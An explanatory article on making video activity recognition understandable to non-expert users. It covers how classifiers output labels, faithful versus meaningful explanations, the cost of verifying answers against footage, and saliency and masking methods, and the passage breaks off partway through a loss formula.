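# Explaining Video Activity Recognition to Non-Expert Users

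## What a video classifier outputs and what its user must judge

Video activity recognition is the task of inferring from footage which activities take place and when. The software is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it outputs a label without reasons. Researchers who work on explanation try to supply reasons in a form that lets users judge the label. These users are often non-experts, meaning people who must act on the output without training in machine learning, though they may know the filmed activity very well.

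Suppose such a user asks whether the person in a cooking video cut a carrot, and the system answers yes. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a question-answering system for kitchen footage. Along with the answer, the system shows the relevant stretch of video, a ranked list of candidate activities (cutting a carrot on a cutting board, cutting a carrot on a plate, cutting an orange on a plate) and a score for each component. In the example, "cut" scores 100% and "carrot" only 60%, so a user who saw only the yes would not know that the carrot was in doubt.

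### From frames to an answer

The kitchen system starts with a frame-level classifier, a model that labels each frame, or still image, of a video on its own before any grouping over time. Ordinary image classifiers pick one label from a list, and their scores add up to one, so a high score for "carrot" lowers the score for "knife". But one kitchen frame may need labels for an action, an object and a place, so Roy and colleagues changed the network's last layer to give each of 28 labels its own score between 0 and 1. Labels that score above a threshold count as "present", and the rest count as "absent".

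The labels of neighbouring frames often disagree. Roy and colleagues illustrate this with an invented video of five frames and three labels ("eat", "cut" and "carrot"), in which a second, probabilistic model corrects the frame labels by using the relations between labels and between successive frames:

| Frame | Labels from the frame-level classifier | Corrected scores: eat / cut / carrot | Most probable activity |
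|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cut, carrot | 0.1 / 0.9 / 1.0 | cut carrot (0.87) |
| 2 | cut | 0.0 / 1.0 / 0.8 | cut carrot (0.75) |
| 3 | carrot | 0.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 | cut carrot (0.91) |
| 4 | eat | 0.9 / 0.1 / 0.7 | eat carrot (0.79) |
| 5 | eat, carrot | 1.0 / 0.2 / 0.9 | eat carrot (0.82) |

Consecutive frames with the same activity then form a segment. Frames 1 to 3 become a cutting segment, and frames 4 and 5 an eating segment. The classifier missed the carrot in frame 2 and the cutting in frame 3, but the user sees neither gap. This is usually a benefit, but it also means that a segment that looks continuous can be based on incomplete detections.

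Other systems don't form segments. *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) uses networks that classify every frame, then averages their outputs over the whole video to get one answer, so the order of the frames doesn't affect the average.

Scores need some care. A 60% for "carrot" looks like a six-in-ten chance that there is a carrot, but it is only that if somebody has checked the model's scores against how often it turns out to be right. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, give a striking instance. When they fed their classifiers clips at 512 by 512 pixels instead of the 224 by 224 of training, confidence on the otherwise untouched clips fell from 0.855 to 0.215. Nothing in the filmed scene had changed. Thresholds add a choice of their own, since a carrot at 60% counts as present with a cut-off of 50% and as absent with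 one of 70%. (The kitchen system's final answer comes from the most probable combination of labels, so there the cut-off matters only at the first step.)

### Single frames and clips

A frame-level classifier cannot use movement, so it relies on appearance, such as objects, postures and the room. These cues help a lot with cooking. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) measured the kitchen system's frame-level classifier with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels shared by prediction and truth divided by the number that appear in either. The classifier scored 0.861 without modelling time, and 0.869 once they added the second model. The first score may overstate its performance because, according to the 2020 paper, the test frames came from the same 17 videos as the training frames. The 2023 paper, however, lists identical frame counts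 but assigns 14 videos to training and 3 to testing.

Some activities can't be identified from a single frame. Vasu and colleagues tested their method on Something-Something V2, a collection of clips with separate labels for pushing something from left to right and pushing it from right to left. A still of a hand against a cup fits both labels. Appearance can also mislead a model where a person would have no trouble. In *MoCLIP-Lite* (2025), a model using appearance alone labelled archery as "nunchucks", and the label was corrected when the researchers added information about motion.

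A clip model takes several frames, in order, as one input, so it can use motion directly. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) comes close to isolating what the order adds, though the task was recognising who is moving rather than what they are doing. The researchers gave image models the same frames as the video models, but as unconnected stills. This closed much of the accuracy gap, but the image models remained less confident.

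A clip model can use motion, but it may not. Vasu and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly labels a clip "put-down plate". It might depend on the plate, in which case it will fail when a hand covers the plate or someone puts down a flat lid. Or it might depend on the downward movement, in which case lowering any other object could produce the same label. Accuracy figures do not distinguish between the two cases. The researchers therefore searched for the few frames whose movement a classifier needs, replacing all the others with copies of a neighbouring frame to stop the motion. On five kitchen clips that the classifier labelled "wash", the search kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames, with confidence at about 90%. The classifier was probably relying on the sink and the running water. Five clips are very few, and Vasu and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis to test by freezing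 the whole clip on one frame and checking whether the classifier still labels it "wash".

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation justifies one output for one input, such as why this video got a yes for the carrot. A global explanation describes how the model arrives at its outputs in general. Nourani and colleagues chose local explanations for their kitchen users, who had no data expertise, and they note that global ones are hard to produce for deep networks. Users can still draw general conclusions from several local explanations. Someone who checks a dozen carrot answers and keeps finding "orange" as the runner-up may conclude, as Roy and colleagues suggest, that the system confuses the two because of their colour. A user's beliefs about how the system works and where it fails make up their mental model. These beliefs can be wrong, and a dozen answers from one kitchen is a small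 sample.

Explanations also differ in whether they are added to a finished classifier or built into it. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate procedure to probe or imitate a finished classifier. Vasu and colleagues' search for the necessary frames is post-hoc and leaves the classifier unchanged. Other models are built so that a person can follow how they work. DANCE, the system in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025), bases its predictions on concepts, which are recurring features that serve as units of explanation. Its concepts cover motion, objects and scenes, and the user sees the ones on which the label depends.

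Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage of working on existing classifiers and needing no fixed vocabulary of concepts. Roy and colleagues object that the added procedure is not guaranteed to match the model that made the decision. Zachary Lipton also warned in 2018 that developers can tune post-hoc explanations until people like them, regardless of what the model is doing, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) repeats this concern.

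Building the explanation into the system solves only part of the problem. In the kitchen system, users can inspect only the second model. They can find out that the label "carrot" in certain frames led to the answer "yes", but not why the first model gave those pixels that label.

### Four questions about one answer

The user looking at the carrot answer has several things to judge, and they are easy to run together.

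Verification means checking the classifier's label against the footage instead of taking it on trust. This shows whether the label is right, at least when the activity is visible in the footage.

The user must also judge whether the explanation is faithful to the model, which watching the video cannot establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and distinguishes it from persuasiveness. Nourani and colleagues call the same property veracity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns language models, proposes a workable test based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the kitchen example, one could show people the carrot answer with or without its explanation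 and ask them what the system will answer when the person slices an orange. A cruder check is to scramble the model's learned parameters and see whether the explanations change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that a method whose explanations stay the same after such scrambling explains nothing about the model.

An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the model's label is wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that in science, even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can be false about the world. In the simpler case where a video classifier wrongly answers yes because it mistook an orange for a carrot, a faithful explanation will point at the orange, which is what the user needs to see.

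Meaningfulness is how well an explanation fits human reasoning about the scene. An explanation can be meaningful without being faithful, and vice versa. Suppose the classifier really does identify the "wash" clips by the sink. An explanation that marks the motionless sink is then faithful, but it means little to a supervisor who wants to know whether someone washed their hands, because the sink is there all day. Highlighting the seconds in which two hands rub together under the tap would convince anyone, but it would be unfaithful to this classifier. A similar case has occurred with text. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment in which Feng and colleagues removed the words a model did not need without lowering its accuracy. People found what remained nonsensical and did worse at their task.

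Only a trial with people can show whether the explanation helps that person decide, and good results on the other questions do not guarantee that it will. *TraCE* (2026), which presents another concept-based method for video, cautions that people can trust explanations too much, since a plausible explanation does not guarantee that the model is behaving correctly. Explanations can also do harm. In Nourani and colleagues' experiment, people who got explanations meant for different questions made more errors than people who got none.

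### Who has to judge

The users considered here include security staff, care workers, laboratory supervisors and reviewers of recorded footage. Roy and colleagues describe a supermarket system that flags a shopper's behaviour as suspicious. Without an explanation, staff may detain someone who did nothing, and if there was a theft, a casual observer may not be able to see it in the video. They also trained their system on footage of technicians handling hazardous chemicals, where the aim is to check that people follow the protocol. They ran their user studies only on cooking videos, because judging the laboratory videos requires a domain expert.

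Domain expertise helps a user judge a model's labels, but not necessarily the model itself. A nurse who can see at a glance that a patient is trying to stand up can tell whether the label "standing up" is right, but the model may depend on different cues from the ones she uses. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) compared over 3,000 people with a video model on 36 kitchen clips. They cropped each clip step by step to the smallest regions in which at least half of the viewers still recognised the action, then cropped once more. At that last step, people's recognition of "cut" dropped by 36.59 percentage points and the model's confidence by 1.21. For "close" and "put", the model's confidence rose slightly.

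Part of that contrast comes from the study's design. The researchers chose the cropping point where people fail, so human accuracy was bound to drop sharply, and they compared people's accuracy with a model's confidence. However, their analysis of what the crops contained also suggests a difference. People depended on a few critical details, especially the hand and the object it was handling, while the model relied more on surrounding objects and general visual features. A user who expects the model to succeed and fail on the same views as a person will therefore look for errors in the wrong places.

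The user can then over-rely on the system, by accepting a wrong answer, or under-rely on it, by rejecting a right one. In the supermarket, over-reliance on a "suspicious" label can get an innocent shopper detained, and under-reliance can let a thief leave. How often a user agrees with the system is a poor measure of either. Nourani and colleagues set up their system to answer 16 of 20 questions correctly. A participant who agreed with it 16 times might have made no mistakes, accepting every right answer and rejecting every wrong one. Another who also agreed 16 times might have made eight, by accepting the four wrong answers and rejecting four right ones. Studies of reliance therefore have to record which answers people accepted, as well as how many.

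## Why activity labels are hard to check against footage

To count how often people accept wrong answers, researchers must know which answers are wrong. For video, they rely on annotators, who watch the footage and write down what happens and when. Annotators often disagree, and a user who checks a label faces the same difficulties, usually with less time and without the annotators' instructions.

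### Vague beginnings and endings

It is hard to say exactly when someone starts to eat. *Video Activity Localisation with Uncertainties in Temporal Boundary* (Huang et al., 2022) shows three videos in which annotators marked an eating activity by hand, using a different but reasonable interpretation of "eating" in each. The marked stretch begins when the person grabs the food in one video and with the bite in another. In the third, it also covers taking a plate from a desk and mixing the food.

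Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017), in *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, measured this kind of disagreement by asking crowd workers to mark again the start and end of activities in two annotated collections. Charades has 9,848 videos of everyday activities at home and 157 activity labels, while MultiTHUMOS contains sports videos. They measured agreement as intersection over union, which is the time that both marked stretches share divided by the time that either covers. Agreement averaged 72.5% for Charades and 58.7% for MultiTHUMOS. For comparison, two people who each mark ten seconds, starting 1.6 seconds apart, agree at 72%. If they each mark only two seconds, the same gap lowers their agreement to 11%. This probably helps explain why the workers agreed less on short activities. In Charades, the median disagreement was 0.9 seconds at the start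 and 1.4 seconds at the end.

*Diagnosing Error in Temporal Action Detectors* (2018) describes a similar exercise with ActivityNet, another large video collection. 168 crowd workers re-marked when each activity started and ended, so that each had the original annotation and three new ones. The median agreement between pairs of annotations was 64.1%. The workers disagreed about the timing even though the activities had already been identified for them.

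For many purposes these differences don't matter much. Sigurdsson and colleagues found that a new annotator's marking covered 82.7% of the middle third of an activity. When they left the disputed edges out of the scoring, recognition methods scored about one percentage point higher on Charades, and the same method came first. Someone who wants to know whether the cook cut a carrot can look at only the middle of the segment. The ends do matter for questions about order or duration, such as whether a technician put on gloves before touching a bottle, or whether a nurse washed her hands for twenty seconds.

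### Overlapping words, intentions and results

A cook who slices a carrot also cuts it. Roy and colleagues list both "cut" and "slice" as example actions in their kitchen system, which answers yes only if every part of the question matches a label. If the system has labelled a segment "cut carrot" and the user asks whether anyone sliced a carrot, it can answer no. The user will think this is wrong, although the system detected the right movement and vegetable.

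People are less sure of verbs than of objects. Sigurdsson and colleagues showed crowd workers the Charades videos and asked them to pick the activities that occurred from a list of 157. When two activities shared a verb, such as holding a cup and holding a broom, workers chose the wrong one 0.3% of the time. When two shared an object, such as holding a cup and drinking from a cup, they chose the wrong one 1.3% of the time. Both rates are low, but few of these labels are as close in meaning as "cut" and "slice". In the carrot example from the previous section, the system gave the cutting a high score and the carrot a lower one. A person would more likely have trouble with the verb, so the scores don't reliably show which part of the answer a user will find hard to check.

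Some labels also imply an intention. *Online Spatiotemporal Action Detection and Prediction via Causal Representations* (2020), a thesis on recognising actions as a video plays, defines an action as an event that happens because someone wanted it to. By this definition, lying down is an action and a fall is only an event, but a still of a patient on the floor could show the result of either. Sigurdsson and colleagues avoid the problem by counting anything a person does as an activity, whether intended or not. But users often need to know the intention. Roy and colleagues mention a parcel on a porch, which a thief might take or a delivery driver might touch a second time after forgetting to scan it. Both people reach for the parcel in the same way, so the user may need later footage, or facts that no camera recorded, to tell them apart.

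What people do before and after can help. Someone who puts on clothes and shoes and then opens a door is probably leaving the house. Sigurdsson and colleagues sorted the Charades videos into 30 groups by the activities that occur together and treated each group as an intention. A neural network of the time picked the right group for only 15.1% of videos. Networks have improved since, and the groups were a rough substitute for people's actual intentions.

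Other labels imply a result. "Open the fridge" means the door was shut before and open afterwards, so a user has to compare at least two moments to check it.

### Hidden and fleeting evidence

In the cropping experiment by Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, people needed to see the hand and the object it was handling to identify the activity. A cook who turns away from the camera hides both. The user then cannot confirm or reject the label, but the kitchen system will still output yes or no, perhaps based on the chopping board and the cook's posture. Distance and low resolution have a similar effect. The networks that Sigurdsson and colleagues tested did best on medium-sized figures, about 50 to 80 pixels, and worse on smaller or larger ones. When the figure is small, the classifier is therefore more likely to be wrong, and the user can also see little detail to check the label against.

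Some errors are easy to see if the viewer looks at the right frame. One of the networks in the same study labelled empty couches "lying on a couch", and anyone who looks at the frame will notice that nobody is there. But at 25 frames a second, a wrong label that lasts five frames is on screen for a fifth of a second, which is too short for most people to read it and compare it with the picture. In a two-minute video, those five frames take up one pixel of a progress bar 600 pixels wide.

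### 84,000 decisions in two minutes

A two-minute video at 25 frames a second has 120 × 25 = 3,000 frames. The kitchen system's classifier decides on 28 labels in every frame, which makes 3,000 × 28 = 84,000 decisions. If 2% of them are wrong, there are 1,680 errors. Checking every decision at one second each would take a person more than 23 hours.

The 2% is an illustrative assumption, but it is probably the right order of magnitude. The kitchen system's Jaccard index was 0.869 with both models in use. If each frame has three true labels, for an action, an object and a place, that score corresponds to about 1.4% wrong decisions when every faulty frame is missing one label, or about 1.9% when every faulty frame has one label swapped for another.

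Nourani and colleagues also report a Hamming loss of 0.1200. This measure is normally the share of decisions that are wrong, so a value of 0.1200 would mean 10,080 errors in the two-minute video, or more than three per frame. That is hard to reconcile with the Jaccard index unless nearly all of the 28 labels appear in the faulty frames, so they may have calculated the loss differently.

The effect of 1,680 errors depends on where they fall. If they are scattered at random, most wrong labels last for one frame and sit between correct frames. The system's second model can correct many of these from the neighbouring frames, and Roy and colleagues suggest merging windows of several frames when grouping, so that no segment is only a few frames long. Nearly all the errors could then disappear, and the answers would be right.

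However, consecutive frames look almost the same, so a classifier that mistakes an orange for a carrot in one frame will probably do so in the next. Each of these frames contains two errors, because the classifier marks "carrot" as present and "orange" as absent. The same 1,680 errors could therefore be 840 frames in a row, or nearly 34 seconds of someone cutting an orange under the label "cut carrot". Because neighbouring frames have the same labels, the second model is unlikely to change them, and grouping turns them into one segment that looks just like a correct one on the screen.

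Grouping can also introduce errors. If a cook tastes the soup for half a second, or about 12 frames, a system that averages over a longer span may delete the tasting. Sigurdsson and colleagues tested several methods, averaging each one's scores over spans of 4% of the video's length (1.2 seconds on average), and all but one improved. Results for individual activities were mixed, even with the span that worked best for the network being tested. Relative to the unsmoothed version, its accuracy rose by 32.4% for closing a window and fell by 24.7% for holding a broom. A user who knows only the error rate per frame therefore cannot work out how many of the answers are wrong.

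### Checking a yes and checking a no

The kitchen system answers questions about whether something happened at any point in a video, so a single instance is enough to confirm a yes. Roy and colleagues use the question of whether a person washed their hands, for which the system might highlight the segment from 1:00 to 1:10. The user can confirm a yes by watching those ten seconds and seeing hands under the tap. To confirm a no, the user has to watch the whole video. This takes 12 times as long as checking the segment if the video is two minutes long, and 90 times as long if it is 15 minutes, as some videos in the cooking collection are.

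For the two-minute video, the costs of checking are as follows:

| System's answer | What happened | What the user has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with a ten-second segment | The segment shows the activity | 10 seconds |
| Yes, with a ten-second segment | The segment shows something else | 10 seconds to reject the segment, and up to 2 minutes to find the right answer |
| No | The activity never took place | 2 minutes |
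| No | The system missed the activity | About 1 minute on average, if the activity is equally likely at any point |

A system's "yes" can be correct even when the segment it shows as evidence is wrong. If the question is whether someone washed their hands and the ten-second segment shows them rinsing a knife, they may still have washed their hands later in the video.

When the kitchen system answers no to whether a person washed their hands, it highlights partial matches, such as the person washing a knife. Watching a highlighted segment can show that the answer is wrong, if the person is in fact washing their hands, but it cannot confirm that the answer is right. In Roy and colleagues' example, the segment runs from 0:20 to 0:35. If the video were two minutes long, the person could have washed their hands in the other 105 seconds without the system detecting it.

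A user who has no particular question and wants to find out what the system missed must also watch the whole video while keeping all 28 labels in mind. Checking several questions in one viewing takes less time per question, but watching for several things at once is harder. Users are therefore probably less likely to catch missed activities than any other kind of error.

### Explanations as a means of verification

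Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory of explanations in *In Search of Verifiability*. They consider a person who receives a recommendation from an AI system and makes the final decision. Researchers call it complementary performance when the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation contributes to this only as far as it lets the person verify the recommendation.

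Their main example is a maze. The system reports that there is a way through, and without an explanation the person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path. They can then accept the answers that pass and spend their effort on the mazes where the drawn path fails. This way, the person and the system together can do better than the person alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person. But the check can only confirm an answer, not refute it, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another way through. Similarly, if a video system answers yes but points to the wrong segment, the user can't tell whether the activity happens elsewhere in the video.

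Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments in which people worked with an AI system. In 21, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the system's recommendation, and the pair did not outperform both the person alone and the system alone. In five, they judged that the explanation did allow verification, and the pair outperformed both. In the other three, the pair also outperformed both, but so did people who saw only the recommendation and a confidence score, so the explanations may have added nothing.

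If the theory is right, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If a program separate from the kitchen classifier found the ten seconds of hand-washing, the clip would not be a faithful explanation of the classifier's "yes", but the user could check the answer just as well. A faithful display that marked only the sink would not show whether anyone had washed their hands. Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what a system can do. Someone who wants to debug or audit the classifier needs a different kind of explanation.

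The 29 results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allow verification. The five successes come from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, which differ from predicting crime or income in many ways besides verifiability. Their sorting is also coarse. They list a 2021 experiment with kitchen videos, by Mahsan Nourani and others, under explanations that show feature importance and do not allow verification. That description fits component scores such as 60% for "carrot", but not the video segments in the interface Nourani and colleagues described in 2020, because a user can check a yes answer against those segments.

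An explanation can also help by exposing a gross error, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld, who give this example, acknowledge experiments in which people did better because explanations revealed such errors. They think this is rare, because a system can be wrong for plausible reasons or right for bad ones. A user who rejects every answer with an odd explanation will therefore reject some correct answers.

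Complementary performance is a demanding standard. Roy and colleagues found that people who used the kitchen system with explanations answered faster and more accurately than people who used it without them. Those gains are useful to someone with many recordings to review, even if the system would have done better alone.

Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of over-reliance as accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, it makes sense to accept the system's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person deferred to the system when it was more likely to be right. One strategy they describe is to accept every positive answer from a system that rarely gives false positives and scrutinise only the negative answers. For video this is sound advice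 but slow to follow, since negative answers take the longest to check.

### What people do when checking is costly

One of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of being right, and accept it unchecked when the effort doesn't seem worth it. They varied the effort and the benefit in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. Some also saw the suggested path highlighted in the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

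The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take a lot of work to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Other participants got the same kind of path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

To make the errors as obvious as possible, the researchers also coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions, though each saw only about three. In another study, over-reliance fell when participants could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. The last study measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up about 19 credits more, out of a possible 100, for a highlighted path than for a written explanation.

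These results make it hard to see over-reliance as a fixed human weakness, but they don't confirm the whole theory. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that highlighting would also help in the medium-sized mazes. It didn't, and they suggested that these mazes may not have been hard enough. That may be true, but without a separate measure of effort, researchers could explain away many of the theory's failed predictions in this way.

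The researchers acknowledge other limits. The stakes were low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. The explanations were perfect, in that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The researchers also mention clinicians who had no time to study explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Security staff monitoring many screens might well also prefer evidence of validation to individual explanations.

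### From mazes to video

A video segment shown with a "yes" answer is like a highlighted path through a maze, because the user can check it quickly instead of searching. If the maze results carry over, segments should reduce over-reliance more for a 15-minute recording than for a ten-second clip, which the user could easily watch in full. Component scores and written descriptions should help less than segments, because the user still has to find the matching footage.

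Everyone who looks at a maze can agree on where the walls are, but a user can watch the right ten seconds of video and still not know whether the movement counts as cutting or peeling, or whether the object behind the hand is a carrot. Few video explanations will therefore be as easy to check as the blue path in the maze.

When a system says an activity never happened, it has no single clip to show as proof, but it can still reduce the amount of footage that needs checking. If the kitchen has only one tap, a user who wants to confirm that the cook never washed their hands needs to watch only the moments when the cook is at the sink, perhaps 25 of the 120 seconds. Fok and Weld argue that partial help can be enough, as when a system draws 90% of the path through a maze. However, the same classifier produces the list of moments at the sink, so the user is relying on another negative claim, that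 the cook was not at the sink for the other 95 seconds. That claim is easier to check, because a person standing at a sink is easy to spot in fast playback, whereas a quick rinse of the hands is easy to miss.

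## Showing which frames and regions mattered

When a classifier labels a clip "put down plate", a user may want to know which part of the clip led to that label. Saliency methods score each frame or region by how much it contributed to the prediction. Software usually displays the scores for regions as a heat map over the footage, and can plot the scores for whole frames (temporal saliency) as a curve underneath. Nearly all of these methods are post-hoc. Some calculate the scores from values inside the network, and others change parts of the clip and measure how much the prediction changes.

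### Scores from gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. The simplest gradient method calculates this for every pixel, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* that the resulting maps tend to be noisy, so many methods use the network's last layers instead.

In a convolutional network, a common type for images and video, each layer outputs a stack of small grids. Each grid has high values where the network detected a particular pattern, such as a rim or a hand. A class activation map is a weighted sum of these grids, in which the patterns that count most towards the label get the largest weights. Grad-CAM, a widely used version, sets each weight to the average gradient of the label's score over that pattern's grid. For position (i, j) in frame t, the map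 is:

map(t, i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(t, i, j)

Here Aₖ is the grid for pattern k and wₖ is its weight. Averaging the map over the N positions in each frame gives a curve over time:

curve(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢⱼ map(t, i, j)

Averaging a frame's map values removes information about where in the frame the evidence is. A frame with values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1.0 scores 0.3, and so does a frame with 0.3 at all four positions, although only the first has a clear focus.

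Class activation maps such as Grad-CAM are quick to compute. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) reports that Grad-CAM took less than five seconds per clip on two convolutional networks but could not explain the third network tested, TimeSformer, because of its different architecture. The maps are also much coarser than the footage, so a highlighted patch may be far larger than the hand or plate that produced it.

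The order in which a network processes a clip can also distort the curve. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) studied VideoMamba, which processes a clip's patches one after another and keeps a running summary. One of its passes runs backwards, so the first frame comes last, just before the output. On 300 clips of 16 frames each, a gradient method called Layer-CAM scored the first frame highest 86.7% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. A user who saw these curves might think something important happens at the start of nearly every video.

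Trędowicz and colleagues' method, READ, splits VideoMamba's final summary into contributions from individual patches. It then corrects for how much any content at a given position could have influenced the output. This reduced the share of clips in which the first frame ranked highest to 28.0%, still well above chance.

They also tested READ on COIN, a set of instructional videos in which annotators marked when each step of a task takes place. The highest-scoring frame fell inside the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on the size of the network, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores. The figure for Layer-CAM was only 18% to 37%, perhaps partly because it often picked the first frame. Even with the best method tested, the highest-scoring frame often lies outside the step a person would point to. These figures don't measure faithfulness, since the classifier may well use frames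 outside the marked step to recognise the task.

### Scores from hiding parts of the clip

Perturbation methods need only the classifier's input and output, so they work with any type of network. The simplest one replaces a single frame and measures the loss of confidence:

importance(t) = p(clip) − p(clip with frame t replaced)

Here p is the classifier's confidence in the label. The table below applies the formula to an eight-frame clip that a classifier labels "put down plate" with a confidence of 0.90. The clip and all its numbers are invented.

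| Frame | What the frame shows | Loss when a copy of a neighbouring frame replaces it | Loss when a black frame replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand holds plate above table | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 2 | Plate still above table | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Plate starts to move down | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Plate halfway down | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 5 | Plate touches table | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 6 | Hand lets go | 0.06 | 0.25 |
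| 7 | Hand withdraws | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 8 | Plate alone on table | 0.00 | 0.24 |

With copies, frames 3 to 5 account for 89% of the total loss in confidence, and a curve of the loss would peak clearly at frame 4. With black frames, the share from frames 3 to 5 drops to 52%, because a black frame lowers confidence wherever it appears.

Replacing one frame at a time can also miss evidence. Frames 1 and 2 look almost the same, so replacing either one barely lowers the classifier's confidence, but replacing both might lower it a lot. Many methods therefore hide several parts at once. RISE, for example, hides about half of the regions at random, repeats this many times, and scores each region by the classifier's average confidence when that region was visible.

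Another approach is to search for the smallest part of the clip that keeps the confidence high. Li and colleagues do this with a mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame:

altered clip = M · clip + (1 − M) · blurred clip

Where the mask is 1, the picture stays sharp, and where it is 0, the picture is blurred. In its basic form, the search looks for the mask that minimises:

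λ · (size of M) − p(altered clip)

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Li and colleagues found the two goals hard to balance, so their method, STEP, fixes the mask size in advance. It finds the best mask for each of four sizes, keeping 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clip, then adds these masks together to make a heat map. It also favours regions that change smoothly from frame to frame, because the search may otherwise find scattered pixels that happen to produce high confidence without containing the evidence the network normally relies on.

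### What to put in place of a removed frame

These classifiers expect a fixed number of frames, so something has to fill the gap. Each option affects the motion in the clip and its resemblance to real footage differently:

| Replacement | Effect on motion | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Interrupts the movement and adds a flash | Very unlike ordinary footage |
| Mean colour or mean frame | Interrupts the movement, with a weaker flash | Still unlike ordinary footage |
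| Blurred frame | Leaves large movements visible | Keeps plausible colours and layout |
| Frames in shuffled order | Breaks up the movement and creates new ones | Each picture is real, but the sequence is not |
| Copy of the nearest kept frame | Stops the movement, but may leave a jump between kept frames | Each picture is real, and people do hold still |

If replacing a frame lowers the classifier's confidence, the frame may have contained important evidence, or the new input may be too unusual for it to classify reliably. Gaya-Morey and colleagues had this problem when they filled regions with a solid colour such as black. The classifiers could no longer recognise the activity, whichever region was hidden, so the researchers switched to blur.

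Blur works well for testing whether the classifier needs a particular object. It works less well for testing motion, because a blurred plate is still a pale shape that moves towards the table. Shuffling the frames destroys the original movement, but it may make the plate jump up and down, and the classifier may respond to that. Vasu and colleagues add that shuffling fails for circular movements. Stirring, for example, can still look like stirring with the frames in almost any order.

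*Interpreting video features* (2020) already describes masks that freeze part of a clip by repeating the previous frame, and masks that reverse the order of the selected frames. Reversal keeps all the frames and much of the movement, but it would make putting down a plate look like picking one up. It can therefore show whether the classifier's output depends on the direction of movement, but not whether it depends on movement at all.

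Vasu and colleagues use the nearest kept frame, whether it comes before or after the gap. They write that this reduces the motion to exactly zero, but this is true only within each run of identical copies. If the method keeps only frames 3 and 5 of the invented clip, the plate still jumps from above the table onto it, and that might be enough for the classifier. Copying also removes anything visible only in the replaced frames. If a hand hides the plate in every frame except the fourth, replacing that frame removes the plate as well as the movement.

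### Separate masks for where and when

In the invented clip, frame 4 could matter because it shows a plate or because the plate is moving. A single heat map doesn't distinguish these reasons, so Vasu and colleagues compute two masks. The "where" mask marks regions within frames, and the "when" mask has one value for each frame. Most of the classifiers they explain have one output for the noun ("plate") and another for the verb ("put down"). The noun output is meant to guide the "where" mask, and the verb output is meant to guide the "when" mask.

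The method starts with two faint masks and repeats these steps 500 times, which takes about 12 seconds for an eight-frame clip:

1. Blur everything outside the "where" mask.
2. Replace each frame with a "when" value of 0.5 or less by a copy of the nearest kept frame, including its blurred areas.
3. Run the classifier on the altered clip and adjust both masks to reduce a combined penalty, or loss.

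In the second step, each frame is either kept or replaced, so a tiny change to the mask usually has no effect and the method has no gradient to follow. Blending several frames would solve this but create ghost images. Vasu and colleagues therefore give the classifier unblended copies of frames, but calculate the adjustments to the mask as if the frames had been blended.

The loss for each clip is:

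loss = −log p(noun) − log p(verb) + λ₁ · (excess "where" area) + λ₂ · (excess "when" area) + λ₃ · (roughness) + λ₄ · (regions marked in replaced frames)

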